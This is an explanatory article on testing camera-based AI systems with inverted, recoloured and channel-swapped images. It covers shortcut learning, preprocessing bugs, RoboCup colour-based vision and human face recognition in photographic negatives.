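# Inverted and recoloured camera images as tests of machine perception

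## The robot with an inverted lens, and the terms needed

Engineers can test a camera-based system by changing how a scene becomes pixels without changing the scene. They may invert the colours, rotate the hues, swap two colour channels or move the camera, then check whether the system still does the right thing. Such tests are part of the study of robustness in machine perception, or how well a system keeps working when its input changes.

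A very simple case is the robot in Scott Alexander's thought experiment *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), which carries a camera and a laser on a turret. It rolls forward a set distance, sweeps the camera round and measures the average colour of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the part of the world that corresponds to the blue patch in the image, and rolls on. An observer would take it for a machine that destroys blue objects.

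Then somebody puts a lens over the camera that inverts the image, so that white comes out black and blue comes out yellow. The robot now shoots at yellow things. It does not shoot the person with the lens to stop them, because its program contains nothing about lenses. It also does not work out that blue things now look yellow and start aiming at those. Alexander even adds a side module with human-level intelligence, which notices the inversion and knows that the laser is hitting the wrong things, but the robot keeps shooting at them. He uses the story to question whether the robot has a goal at all. A tester can simply observe that the robot now shoots at different objects, although the room and everything in it are the same as before.

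The robot also repeatedly zaps a blue hologram while ignoring the grey projector that produces it. This is a different kind of failure because the hologram, unlike the lens, adds something new to the room.

### From the scene to the numbers

The lens changes the robot's *input mapping*, the whole route from scene to numbers: lens, sensor, colour processing and the order in which the software stores the colour channels. A program receives a colour image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides). Each number is an integer from 0 (none of that light) to 255 (the most the format allows). An image of 800 by 600 pixels, the example in the Stanford lecture slides of Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), contains 800 × 600 × 3 integers, or 1.44 million. The robot's "blue value" is the number in the blue channel. A pure blue pixel is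 (0, 0, 255) and a yellow one is (255, 255, 0).

Dividing each value by 255 gives a number x between 0 and 1. A *negative image* replaces every x with 1 − x, which turns blue into yellow and white into black. (Alexander's lens also turns red into green, where a strict negative would give cyan, so his lens is only loosely a negative.) Ordinary glass can't do this because it can't add light where an object is black, so testers invert the image in software, between the camera and the program. A *hue rotation* is a milder change that shifts every pixel's hue by the same angle round the colour wheel and leaves white, grey and black unchanged.

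The order of the channels is a convention that varies between software. According to *MLModelScope* (2020), which describes a platform for evaluating models, the image library OpenCV decodes images as blue, green, red for historical reasons, as does the machine-learning framework Caffe, while the frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch use red, green, blue. A robot that reads the third value as blue will shoot at red things if it receives an OpenCV image.

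### Rules that people write and rules that networks learn

The robot's rule fits on one line, and anyone who reads it can predict the effect of the inverted lens, but nobody can write such a rule for recognising a cow. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that for complex problems people usually cannot formalise the rule they want, so they have a machine estimate it from examples. The result is often a *classifier*, a program that takes an image and picks one label from a fixed set. In the slides of Li and colleagues, the set starts with dog, cat, truck and plane.

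Many image classifiers are *convolutional networks*, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, in all three channels, and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative ones on its right gives a large sum where a bright area borders a dark one, and about zero on an even surface. Filters can be small because edges and textures depend only on the pixels in a small region (*Convolutional Neural Networks*, University of Toronto course notes). Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, and pooling layers shrink the grid by keeping one value from each small neighbourhood. These operations preserve the image's two-dimensional layout, as Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) stress in an earlier year's slides. The last layers turn the features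 into one score per label, and the network chooses the label with the highest score.

A negative image affects the first of these steps. If a filter's weights w sum to zero, as an edge filter's roughly do, its output changes from Σwx to Σw(1 − x) = −Σwx, which has the same size but the opposite sign. Many networks then set negative outputs to zero, so an edge that gave a strong signal in one filter now gives none there. A filter for the reverse edge responds instead, if the network has one. Whether later layers treat the two signals alike depends on what they have learned.

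A network learns from *training data*, images with known labels. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match most of the labels. Developers then measure accuracy on *test data*, images they held back from training. They usually split a single collection at random, so the test images closely resemble the training images.

### Shortcuts and distribution shift

A *shortcut* is a feature that gives right answers on the training data but is not the one the designer meant the network to use. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted these images by at least three rules, using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position. It did very well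 on new images with the same arrangement, but could only guess once position no longer indicated the answer. The network was fully connected, which means that every unit takes in the whole image. The design of a convolutional network rules out this shortcut, but not others. Geirhos and colleagues also cite classifiers that use grass to identify cows, and a pneumonia classifier for X-ray scans that had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan.

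Alexander suggests that the robot might be a surgical one that destroys cancer cells carrying a blue dye. It becomes a case of the same kind if we suppose that its designers trained it instead of programming it. If every cancer cell in the training images is blue, a rule based on the colour and a rule based on the cell's outline score equally well, and more images from the same laboratory won't show which one the robot learned. A negative image might, because it removes the blue but leaves the outlines in place. The test is imperfect, since inversion also exchanges light and dark, which may cause a rule based on outline to fail too. A hue rotation at least never turns white into black.

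The robot's and the classifiers' problems both begin with a *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a system was built or trained on and those it now receives. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real use, describes this as a change of mixture. Each source of images d, such as a particular camera, has its own distribution P_d of images and labels. The training data are a mixture of these distributions, Σ q_d P_d, with a weight q_d for each source, and the weights are different in use. A camera absent from the training data has a weight of zero in the training mixture.

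Two of their datasets come close to the robot's situation. One holds 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, automatic cameras that ecologists leave in the wild, and the model must name the animal in photographs from cameras that were not in its training data. In the other, the model must find tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. Earlier work on similar data suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the slides. In both datasets, models trained in the standard way were substantially less accurate on the new sources. But neither dataset isolates the input mapping. Photographs from a new camera trap differ in colour and angle, but also in light, plants and mix of animals, so a drop in accuracy has several possible causes.

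### Why change only the input mapping

Inverting the image removes most of those candidates. The scene and the right answer stay the same, which makes the inversion a *label-preserving change*. If the behaviour differs, the difference comes from how the system reads its input. A negative also loses no information, since inverting the file a second time returns the original exactly. Blur destroys detail, and a table may hide an object from a camera in a new position, so a failure under either change could be due to lost information.

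Whether a change to an image preserves the label depends on the question the system has to answer. A negative doesn't change the answer to "Is there a dog?", but "What colour is the dog?" has one answer for the scene and another for the image, so the tester must decide beforehand which one counts. For Alexander's robot, the scene presumably counts, since its builder wanted it to shoot blue things.

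Koh and colleagues value artificial shifts for clean analysis, but they point out that some models withstand image corruptions and still fail on a new dataset. They also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard collection of photographs but consistently reduced it on satellite images. A system that copes with negatives therefore still needs a separate test with a new camera.

### Robustness on average and in the worst case

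"Robust" can mean two quite different things, and Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate them with formulas. Let f be a classifier and x an image whose right label is y. Ordinary accuracy is the probability P(f(x) = y). Now let c be a change drawn from a set C, with each change weighted by how often it occurs in the world. Robustness on average is the expected accuracy over those draws:

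E_{c∼C} [ P(f(c(x)) = y) ]

Robustness in the worst case supposes an opponent, who adds a small distortion δ to the pixel values and picks the one that hurts most, within a size limit b:

min_{‖δ‖ < b} P(f(x + δ) = y)

An image with such a crafted distortion is called an *adversarial* image. The size limit does not suit colour changes, because a negative turns a black pixel white, which is the largest change possible. A tester can instead list the allowed changes, such as all hue rotations, and report *worst-case accuracy*, the share of images that the system still gets right after a search for the most harmful change on the list.

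Average and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a classifier gets a hundred images right, but each of twelve hue rotations makes it misclassify a different five. Its average accuracy over the rotations is 95%, but its worst-case accuracy is 40%, because it misclassifies sixty of the images under one rotation or another. A single accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report says which of the two it is.

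Hendrycks and Dietterich built their benchmark, ImageNet-C, to measure the average kind. It applies fifteen corruptions, at five levels of severity, to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The fifteen include brightness and contrast but not inversion, hue rotation or channel swaps, so a good score is at most indirect evidence about how a network handles those three. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) treats two corruptions as overlapping when networks that withstand one also tend to withstand the other. Whether a colour change overlaps with any of the fifteen has to be measured. Researchers have continued to test mainly blur and noise. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take images and text and answer in text, recommends a minimum set of tests before deployment, and its only image changes are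 blur and noise at the three lowest ImageNet-C levels. The other tests cover questions with negations and how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Accidental and deliberate changes

Some changes to the input mapping are accidental, as when somebody replaces the camera or a program stores the colour channels in the wrong order. The natural measure for these is average performance, weighted by how often each accident occurs. Other changes are deliberate. A tester who inverts every image, whatever the system, poses a milder challenge than an attacker who searches for the change that a particular system handles worst. Only worst-case performance is an adequate measure against such an attacker.

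Accidental mismatches between benchmark and use are common enough that *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) sorts them by kind. It lists optics, colour response and bit depth under the sensor and its processing, and colour spaces and cropping under the test protocol, because, it argues, each kind needs its own diagnosis. Opening an image file can also introduce a mismatch. *SysNoise* (2023) traces small differences in pixel values to the libraries that decode JPEG files, some of which use a faster, less exact version of the same calculation. It finds that accuracy drops when a system is trained with one library and used with another.

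Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXray*, measured larger mistakes. They ran standard image classifiers on mobile phones and introduced one fault at a time:

| Fault | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A different method of resizing the image | 1–3% |
| Red and blue channels swapped | 7–19% |
| Values scaled from 0 to 1 where the model expects −1 to 1 | up to 20% |
| Image turned by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

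None of these mismatches triggers a run-time error, so the app keeps naming objects, but less accurately. *MLModelScope* suggests that, intuitively, swapping colour channels should cause errors only for objects defined by their colour. The spread from 7 to 19% loosely fits this, and Qiu and colleagues attribute it to how much each model relies on structure versus absolute pixel values. The rotation result is more surprising, because most of the models were trained with rotated or flipped images.

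Qiu and colleagues find such faults by running the same images through a reference version of the software known to be correct and comparing the numbers at each stage. If the two pixel arrays differ but match once red and blue are swapped, the bug is the channel order. The same check is worth making before any deliberate colour test. If a system already receives images with two channels swapped, its baseline is faulty, and a hue rotation test would measure the combined effect of both changes.

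## Writing down the change and tracing it through a programmed colour rule

Once the pixel values match the reference, the tester can choose a change and write it down as a formula. A name is too vague, since two programs can both "rotate the hue" and produce different images. The table applies the common changes to one sample pixel, a brick red (150, 60, 30). The negative, which is 1 − x on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 255 − v on the scale from 0 to 255.

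| Change | Formula | The sample pixel becomes | Can software undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | v → 255 − v in every channel | (105, 195, 225), light blue | Yes, by repeating it |
| Hue rotation by 120° | H → H + 120° | (30, 150, 60), green | Yes, by rotating back |
| Hue rotation by 180° | H → H + 180° | (30, 120, 150), greenish blue | Yes, by repeating it |
| Red and blue swapped | (R, G, B) → (B, G, R) | (30, 60, 150), blue | Yes, by repeating it |
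| Greyscale | every channel → 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B | (83, 83, 83), dark grey | No |
| Gain per channel, here 0.588, 0.867 and 1 | v → g × v, but at most 255 | (88, 52, 30), brown | Only in part |
| Mirror, image w pixels wide | column c → w − 1 − c | same colour, new column | Yes, by repeating it |
| Upside-down flip, image h pixels high | row r → h − 1 − r | same colour, new row | Yes, by repeating it |

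### What each change keeps

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, define the negative channel by channel, as here, and note that it preserves structure such as edges. Each edge stays in place, but its light and dark sides swap. The overall brightness changes, so a night scene comes out mostly white.

A hue rotation takes a few more steps and usually starts by converting each pixel to HSV, which describes a colour by hue, saturation (how colourful it is) and value (a rough measure of brightness). Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. If M is the largest of the three channel values and m the smallest, then V = M and S = (M − m)/M. When red is the largest channel, H = 60° × (G − B)/(M − m), plus 360° if the result is negative. When green or blue is the largest,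 similar formulas start from 120° and 240° respectively.

For the brick red, M is 150 and m is 30, so V = 150, S = 0.8 and H = 60° × 30/120 = 15°. Adding 120° gives a hue of 135°, and converting back with the same S and V gives (30, 150, 60). A 120° rotation always moves the same three numbers to different channels. A 180° rotation replaces each v with M + m − v, which is 180 − v for this pixel. The negative uses 255 − v, so it also turns the hue by 180° but makes dark colours light and light colours dark. At multiples of 60° the results are whole numbers, and rotating back restores the file exactly. Other angles can leave small rounding errors.

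Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, write the same rotation as H → (H + δ) mod 1, with hue on a scale from 0 to 1, and search for values of δ that mislead a classifier. They keep V fixed because they treat it as carrying the object's structure. This is only roughly right, since pure blue and white both have V = 255 although blue looks far darker. A 180° rotation turns pure blue into pure yellow, which raises the value given by the greyscale formula from 29 to 226.

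Hue rotation can therefore weaken or reverse an edge in brightness. Take a pure green letter on a dark grey background of (76, 76, 76). In greyscale the letter has a value of 150 and stands out clearly. Rotating the hue by 240° turns the letter red and lowers its greyscale value to 76, the same as the background, so anyone who sees only brightness can no longer read it. To change colour but keep perceived lightness, a tester needs a colour space such as CIELAB, which follows human vision more closely. The write-up should name the colour space, because the same rotation angle gives a different image in each.

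Hosseini and Poovendran also shift the saturation, as S → S + δ, and clip the result to the range 0 to 1. Clipping discards information, so software can't always reverse the change. A grey or white pixel has no hue, and programs commonly store its hue as 0°, which is red. Raising the saturation by 0.3 without rotating the hue therefore turns white walls pink.

Swapping the red and blue channels reflects the colour wheel, so hue H becomes 240° − H. Green stays where it is, red and blue change places, and yellow becomes cyan. No single rotation does this, because a rotation moves every hue by the same angle. A system that handles every hue rotation may therefore still fail on images with red and blue swapped.

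Greyscale is the only change in the table that always discards colour. It turns both the brick red and a green of (0, 142, 0) into 83, so the edge between a red fruit and a green leaf can disappear. The weights add up to 1, and green has the largest because people see green light as brighter than red or blue. A program that averaged the three channels equally would preserve the edge, because the brick red would become 80 and this green would become 47.

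A tinted filter multiplies each channel by its own factor, or gain. If all three gains are equal, the image gets lighter or darker while hue and saturation stay the same, at least until a value reaches 255. Unequal gains also change the hue, which moves from 15° to about 23° in the sample pixel. In principle a program can undo the filter by dividing by the gains, but it cannot recover values that the camera cut off at 255, and where a gain is very small, rounding merges many dark shades into one.

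The two flips move each pixel without changing its colour. In an 800-by-600 image with columns numbered from 0, mirroring moves the pixel in column 100 to column 699. Mirroring an image and then flipping it upside down rotates it by 180°, as a simple convex lens does when it projects a scene onto a screen.

### When the right answer changes too

Hosseini and colleagues apply the negative to handwritten digits, traffic signs and photographs from ten classes, such as ship and frog. They argue that these classes are distinct enough for a negative to keep its original label, but that this may not be true in ImageNet, which has many closely related classes. Two bird species that differ mainly in plumage would be an example.

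The colour changes don't alter which digit an image shows, but rotating a 6 by half a turn makes it a 9. Flipping a 6 only top to bottom produces a mirror-image 9, which many people would still call a 9. Mirroring a "left turn only" sign turns it into a "right turn only" sign. In these cases the changed image has a new correct label, and a classifier that gives that label has read the image correctly.

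Traffic lights are harder because they signal by both colour and position. A 120° hue rotation makes a lit red lamp look green but leaves it at the top. An upside-down flip keeps it red but moves it to the bottom. A negative makes the lit lamp the darkest of the three and turns the housing white. The car still has to stop, and a tester may reasonably mark "go" as a dangerous response. It is harder to fault the system for that response, especially if the two cues always agreed in its training data.

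Colour is often the only cue that a fruit is ripe. The hue rotation that turns (150, 60, 30) into (30, 150, 60) makes a ripe tomato look unripe. In principle, rotating the hues back restores the image, but only a system that knows or can infer the angle can do this. If nothing else in the picture reveals the rotation, a robot that leaves the tomato on the plant is doing as well as it can. In greyscale, it may be impossible to tell whether the tomato is ripe. So before running a colour test, the tester should also check whether somebody who doesn't know about the change could get the right answer from the image.

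### Why no glass lens can do what Alexander's does

Alexander's lens pairs red with green, not with cyan as the negative does. No single hue rotation gives his pairs either, because blue to yellow is half a turn and red to green is a third. His pairs fit a description of colour with three axes: white to black, red to green and blue to yellow. CIELAB roughly follows these axes, and software could invert an image by reversing all three.

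The type of inversion affects which objects the robot shoots. Through Alexander's lens, a red object looks green, which has little or no blue, so the robot ignores it. In the negative, the same object looks cyan, with a blue value of 255, so the robot fires.

Ordinary glass can produce neither inversion, because at each wavelength it lets through some fraction t of the light. If a white wall sends 100 units of light and a black cat sends 3, the camera receives 100t and 3t, so the cat never comes out brighter than the wall. Photographic film does produce negatives, but it first records the scene and then needs fresh light to shine through the record. Glass can turn a picture upside down, because that only requires redirecting the light.

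A real version of the lens would therefore contain a sensor and a display, like the electronic goggles that rotate colours for human wearers. A tester who inverts the image in software should say whether they inverted the stored values or the amounts of light, because image files don't store values in proportion to the light. In the common sRGB format, a pixel value of 128 represents about 22% as much light as white. Inverting the stored value gives 127, almost the same grey. Inverting the amount of light gives 78%, which the file stores as about 229, a very light grey.

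### Two rules for blue

Suppose the blue threshold in Alexander's program is 150. A more careful programmer might instead require blue to exceed both red and green by more than 150. The next table shows whether the program fires under each rule when an object in one of eight pure colours fills the camera's view.

| Object | Pixel | Threshold rule | Threshold rule, negative | Difference rule | Difference rule, negative |
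|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | (0, 0, 255) | fires | – | fires | – |
| Yellow | (255, 255, 0) | – | fires | – | fires |
| Red | (255, 0, 0) | – | fires | – | – |
| Green | (0, 255, 0) | – | fires | – | – |
| Cyan | (0, 255, 255) | fires | – | – | – |
| Magenta | (255, 0, 255) | fires | – | – | – |
| White | (255, 255, 255) | fires | – | – | – |
| Black | (0, 0, 0) | – | fires | – | – |

The threshold rule fires for half of the colours, and in the negative it fires for the other half instead. The test in a negative is 255 − B > 150, which holds when the object's own blue value, B, is below 105. An object with a blue value from 105 to 150 is safe in both the original image and the negative.

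More surprisingly, the first column of results shows that the robot shoots at white objects even without a lens. A white object reflects plenty of blue light as well as red and green, and the rule tests only the blue value. If the robot's room held only blue, red, green, yellow and black objects, an observer would see it hit the blue ones every time and conclude that it destroys blue objects. Adding a sheet of white paper would show that it shoots at white ones too. The robot leaves Alexander's grey hologram projector alone only if the projector is dark enough, and would shoot at it if its colour were (180, 180, 180).

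The difference rule does much better on these eight colours, but it doesn't match what people call blue either. It doesn't classify a sky blue of (135, 206, 235) as blue, since blue exceeds green by only 29, or a navy of (0, 0, 128), since no channel reaches 150. The threshold rule classifies the sky blue as blue but not the navy. Each rule compares numbers and agrees with the word "blue" on some objects but not others, and neither contains anything that would stay the same if the numbers changed while the object did not.

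The negative alone does little to help a tester tell the two rules apart. If the room contains only blue and yellow objects, both rules fire at blue in the normal image and at yellow in the negative. Red, cyan and white objects separate them. If red and blue are swapped instead, the difference rule fires only at red, and after a hue rotation of 120° it fires only at green. In greyscale, the difference rule never fires because the three channels are equal, while the threshold rule fires at yellow, cyan and white but no longer at blue, whose grey value is 29.

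Tinted glass cannot make the threshold robot shoot at pure yellow, because pure yellow has a blue value of 0, and 0 times any gain is 0. A yellowish filter that halves the blue values lowers the highest possible one to 127, so the robot stops firing altogether. A tester who counted only wrong shots would record a perfect score, so the count also has to include the blue objects that the robot missed.

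### Robots that played football by colour

RoboCup, a yearly robotics competition, gave many teams direct experience with rules like these. For years, the organisers colour-coded the football field, with an orange ball, a green carpet and, in several leagues, one yellow and one blue goal. The robots recognised objects mainly by sorting pixels into colours.

In *Playing Robot Soccer under Natural Light*, Mayer, Utz and Kraetzschmar describe a typical system. The team set lower and upper limits by hand for the hue, saturation and value of each relevant colour, and the system put every pixel outside these limits into a remainder class called grey. League rules kept the light between 800 and 1,200 lux, and teams tuned their limits at the venue. To test the effect of daylight, the researchers photographed the same carpet and goals in a Munich hall in the evening under fluorescent lamps, in the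 same hall around midday with daylight coming through tinted windows, and in a laboratory in Ulm with windows on one side.

At midday, the average hue of the green carpet moved from 151° to 193°, towards blue, while that of the blue goal moved only from 210° to 218°, so the gap between them shrank from 59° to 25°. The yellow goal moved from 44° to 78°, towards yellow-green. For some colours, the limits that fitted one setting did not overlap with those that fitted another. Limits wide enough for every setting let in too many wrong pixels in each.

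The light is part of the scene, not the input mapping, but it changed the pixel values almost as a tinted filter would. A white wall that read (255, 255, 255) in the evening read (150, 221, 255) at midday. Dividing the midday values by the evening values gives the gains in the table at the start of this section. A cyan marker on one of the robots read (199, 255, 255) in the evening. Multiplying it by the same gains predicts (117, 221, 255), and the camera recorded (117, 226, 255). The match may be partly luck, since several of these values are at the 255 ceiling. In the evening, the marker and the wall had differed only in red, by 56, and the low red gain cut that difference to 33. Mayer and colleagues could no longer find limits that reliably separated the markers from other objects.

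Clouds made the problem worse by changing the average of the green pixels in the Munich hall from (81, 190, 168) to (88, 149, 155) within 14 minutes, making blue the largest channel instead of green. With fixed limits, the system recognised nearly all of the carpet in one image and missed large parts of it in the other. Such a change can happen within one half of a match, when nobody is allowed to retune the robot. Alexander's robot, with its threshold at 150, would have shot at the green carpet in both images.

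Bowdoin College's team posted a picture that one of its robots took in natural light, in which a yellow goalpost looks mostly white. The team says people easily work out that the post is yellow, while a robot doesn't. A rule that selects yellow pixels picks out few on such a post, and widening it to include the post's whitish pixels risks including the white field lines too.

Another league used Sony's four-legged Aibo robots. In *Towards Illumination Invariance in the Legged League*, Sridharan and Stone (2005) replaced the hand-set limits with a lookup table, built from images that people had labelled, which assigned one of ten colours to each of 128 × 128 × 128 possible pixel values. A robot whose table came from bright light, about 1,500 lux, found the ball and scored. At 350 lux, with only the ceiling lamps on, it could not recognise the ball. With a table made in the dim light, the robot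 scored as quickly as it had in bright light, but it became effectively blind when all the lights came on. The dim images therefore contained enough information to play, and the failure came from the mismatch between the table and the light. A tester who suspects that a changed image is too poor to use can check by swapping in a matching table.

The problem persisted for as long as colour rules were in use. The Small Size league supplies all teams with shared software that finds the orange ball and the coloured patches on top of the robots. According to the *ZJUNlict Extended Team Description Paper for RoboCup 2019* (2019), the software worked properly only in fairly specific, stable lighting. Even then, it could miss a fast ball, because motion made the ball's colour paler in the image although neither the light nor the camera had changed.

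The Humanoid league deliberately removed many of the colours. *A Monocular Vision System for Playing Soccer in Low Color Information Environments* (2018) reports that from 2015 the ball only had to be at least half white, the goalposts were white instead of yellow, and the field lines were paint on artificial grass and no longer properly white. Simple colour sorting became unsuitable, so the paper's system relied more on relative brightness and texture. The league changed the scene and not the camera image, so this was a different test from inverting the image. A robot that finds the new ball doesn't need an orange patch, but it might still depend on the ball being lighter than the grass, which a negative would reverse.

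### Channel order and white balance

Most systems today use trained networks instead of hand-written limits, but the pixel values can still be wrong by the time they reach the network. Phones often store an image as YUV, with one brightness value and two colour differences per pixel, and the app has to convert it to RGB. Engineers who ship such systems told Qiu and colleagues that mistakes in this conversion were among the common errors that are hard to detect. Even a correct conversion can cause small differences. *SysNoise* notes that going through YUV rarely gives exactly the same RGB values as decoding the file directly.

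Models also differ in how their input images must be prepared. Qiu and colleagues mention two popular networks, MobileNet, which takes colour channels in the order red, green, blue, and VGG, which takes them in the order blue, green, red. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) calls the results of a mix-up "silent errors". *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) found that it even matters whether the whole numbers are converted to decimals before or after rescaling.

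Rescaling mistakes have a simple formula too. MobileNet expects values from −1 to 1, so the app should convert each pixel value x, which runs from 0 to 1, to 2x − 1. If it sends x instead, the network receives the same input as if a correct app had processed an image with values (x + 1)/2. Black becomes mid-grey and white stays white, an effect Qiu and colleagues describe as a washed-out picture. Object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, were less affected than the classifiers. Swapped channels and wrong scaling lowered their score by up to 4%.

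Changing the channel order does no harm if the network is trained with the new order. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) permuted the channels in both the training and test images, and the results did not change significantly. This is because swapping two channels along with their first-layer weights leaves the sum of the products unchanged, so for every network that works on RGB there is an equally good one for BGR. Apart from effects at the image border, the same holds for negatives. The sum Σwx + b, where b is a learned constant, stays the same when x is replaced by 1 − x if the weights change sign and the constant becomes b + Σw. A drop in accuracy after a swap or an inversion therefore shows that the network depends on one way of encoding colour, not that the other way is harder to learn.

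White balance is the camera's correction for the colour of the light, which keeps a white shirt white under a yellowish lamp. When the camera misjudges the light, the whole picture has a blue or orange cast. Photographers tend to discard such pictures, so web image collections contain few of them. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) measured how much these colour casts affect networks trained on those collections.

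After correcting the white balance, a camera adjusts contrast, hue and saturation nonlinearly, so multiplying each colour channel by a gain does not reproduce the effect of an early mistake on the finished file. Afifi and Brown started from 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with ten other versions rendered with five settings for the colour of the light and two picture styles. For each pair of a correct photograph and another version, they fitted a formula that computes the new red, green and blue from the old values, their squares and their products. To recolour a new image, their program finds photographs with a similar mix of colours and blends their formulas.

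They recoloured the ImageNet validation images in this way, leaving out 899 greyscale ones, which gave 491,010 test images. Six well-known classifiers lost between 10.2 and 11.2 percentage points of accuracy. Two networks that label every pixel, for example as road or sky, lost only about 2.5 points of pixel accuracy on another dataset. The casts were simulated rather than photographed with misadjusted cameras. The average loss may understate the effect of a strong cast, because one of the five light settings is usually close to the correct one.

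Afifi and Brown also tried to repair badly balanced images with one gain per channel, as traditional white-balance methods do on raw sensor data, and found the results inadequate. The same limit applies to imitating a white-balance fault with three gains. This tests how a system copes with a tint added in software, but a camera with the wrong setting would produce somewhat different colours. To test for a real camera fault, it is safer to retake the pictures with the wrong setting, or to keep the raw sensor data and render it with both the right and wrong settings.

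## Establishing what people can do with the same images

Testers should have people try the changed images before blaming a system for failing on them. If people can still name the objects, the images contain enough information for the task, and a system that fails isn't using it. If people fail too, the change may have removed information the task needs, as converting to greyscale does when the task is to judge whether a tomato is ripe.

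Human failure is weaker evidence than human success. People find some negatives very hard to read, yet *Role of ordinal contrast relationships in face encoding* (Gilad, Meng and Sinha, 2009) points out that a negative photograph of a face is in principle exactly as informative as the normal one. When people fail on a reversible change like this, the image still contains the information, but human vision can't use it. A system that fails on the same images shares a human weakness, which is less surprising than failing where people succeed but may still be unacceptable for the job.

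People also improve with practice, so the baseline depends on when the tester measures it. First-sight performance is how well people do when they first meet the change, without feedback. Performance after practice is how well they do after hours or days with feedback, such as reaching for a cup and missing it. A frozen model's weights no longer change, so seeing many negatives does not improve its performance on the next one, and it should be compared with people at first sight. A model that its developers have trained further on changed images should be compared with practised people. A vision-language model can fall in between if its prompt includes a few changed images with the right answers, in which case people should get the same examples.

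First sight is never quite pure, since many adults have handled film negatives. Image collections from the web probably contain some negatives too.

### Faces in negative and upside down

People are brittle too when they have to recognise a face. Bruce and Langton (1994), in *The use of pigmentation and shading information in recognising the sex and identities of faces*, showed 16 students 28 black-and-white photographs of celebrities. Each student saw seven faces as normal, seven in negative, seven upside down and seven with both changes. (Psychologists call turning a picture upside down "inversion", so the "inverted faces" in their papers have normal colours.) The students first had about two minutes to study a list of the names, and then five seconds to name each face. They got this share right:

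| | Normal brightness | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 94.6% | 55.4% |
| Upside down | 70.4% | 25.1% |

Each face appeared in all four versions, but to different students, so an especially famous face could not favour one version. The list of names also mattered, because in a pilot without it people did so badly that a further drop would not have shown up.

With both changes together, people got 25% of the answers right, which is lower than the separate scores might suggest. If each change caused failures independently, the figure should have been about 55.4% × 70.4% / 94.6% = 41%. Adding the two losses predicts 31%, and the result did not differ significantly from that. Bruce and Langton acknowledge that the effects of independent processes should multiply, but argue that scores under a five-second limit reflect a mixture of speed and accuracy. A tester who combines two changes therefore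 has to measure people on the combination.

Researchers disagree about why faces are so hard to recognise in negatives. A negative reverses the shading that reveals the shape of a face, and it turns dark hair white and pale skin dark. Bruce and Langton tried to separate these effects with laser scans of heads, which they displayed as smooth surfaces without skin or hair colour. Turning these images upside down reliably hurt recognition, but turning them into negatives did not. They concluded that photographic negatives are hard to recognise largely because the tones of skin and hair are reversed.

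Gilad and colleagues trace much of the difficulty of recognising faces in negatives to the area around the eyes. The eyes are darker than the forehead and cheeks in almost any light, as they were in all fifty face images the researchers measured. A negative reverses this, so the researchers made pictures that were negative everywhere except around the eyes. Fifteen people, in three groups of five, tried to name 24 celebrities. The group that saw full negatives named 54% of the faces they knew, and the group that saw negatives with normal eyes named 92%. The third group saw only the eyes, on a blank outline of the head, and named 13%, so the eyes alone don't explain the improvement. In a separate test with nine people, restoring the mouth instead made no significant difference.

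Each group had only five people, but these gaps are large. Human face recognition seems to rely heavily on a brightness relation that holds in nearly all everyday lighting. Lighting a face from below also breaks this relation, and Gilad and colleagues cite an experiment in which faces lit this way were easier to recognise in negative. A network that learned the same relation from photographs would fail on negatives for the same reason.

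The human score also depends on the question. When Bruce and Langton asked whether a face was male or female, negatives made people slower but not less accurate, so measuring only accuracy would not have shown the effect.

Noticing that a picture contains a face is easier still, at least when the image is clear. *Natural Contrast Statistics Facilitate Human Face Categorization* describes an experiment that used scalp electrodes to record brain responses to a rapid series of pictures. The response to normal faces appeared at 5.1% of full contrast and reached full strength at 22.6%. For negative faces, the figures were 10.8% and 69%. People who can detect a negative face in a sharp, bright picture may therefore miss it in a hazy one. Asking people how visible something is also cannot replace asking them what it is. Webb (2021), in *Reversing the Luminance Polarity of Control Faces*, discusses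 negative faces that stand out more than normal ones but are harder to recognise.

Faces are probably an unusually hard case. People recognise other objects in negative much more easily, and in one test they got 97% of negative traffic signs right. But turning a scene upside down affects more than faces. In *Flipping the world upside down* (Beitner, Helbing and colleagues, 2023), people searched for objects in virtual-reality rooms significantly less efficiently when the rooms were upside down.

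### Reversed brightness and reversed hue

The negative of a colour photograph reverses both brightness and hue, so a poor score on it doesn't show which reversal caused the errors. In *Perception and Recognition of Normal and Negative Faces*, Kemp, Pike and colleagues reversed the two separately. According to Sormaz's (2013) summary, people recognised faces less accurately when only the brightness was reversed, but just as accurately as usual when only the hue was. Gilad and colleagues note that reversing the hue has little effect on recognition even though it makes the whole face look bluish green.

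Kemp and colleagues are among those who attribute the effect to shading. *Misaligned and Polarity-Reversed Faces Determine Face-specific Capacity Limits* favours pigmentation, citing more recent evidence. The result about hue is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the pigmentation account, because a green face has unusual pigmentation. It fits better if the relevant property is how light or dark the skin and hair are.

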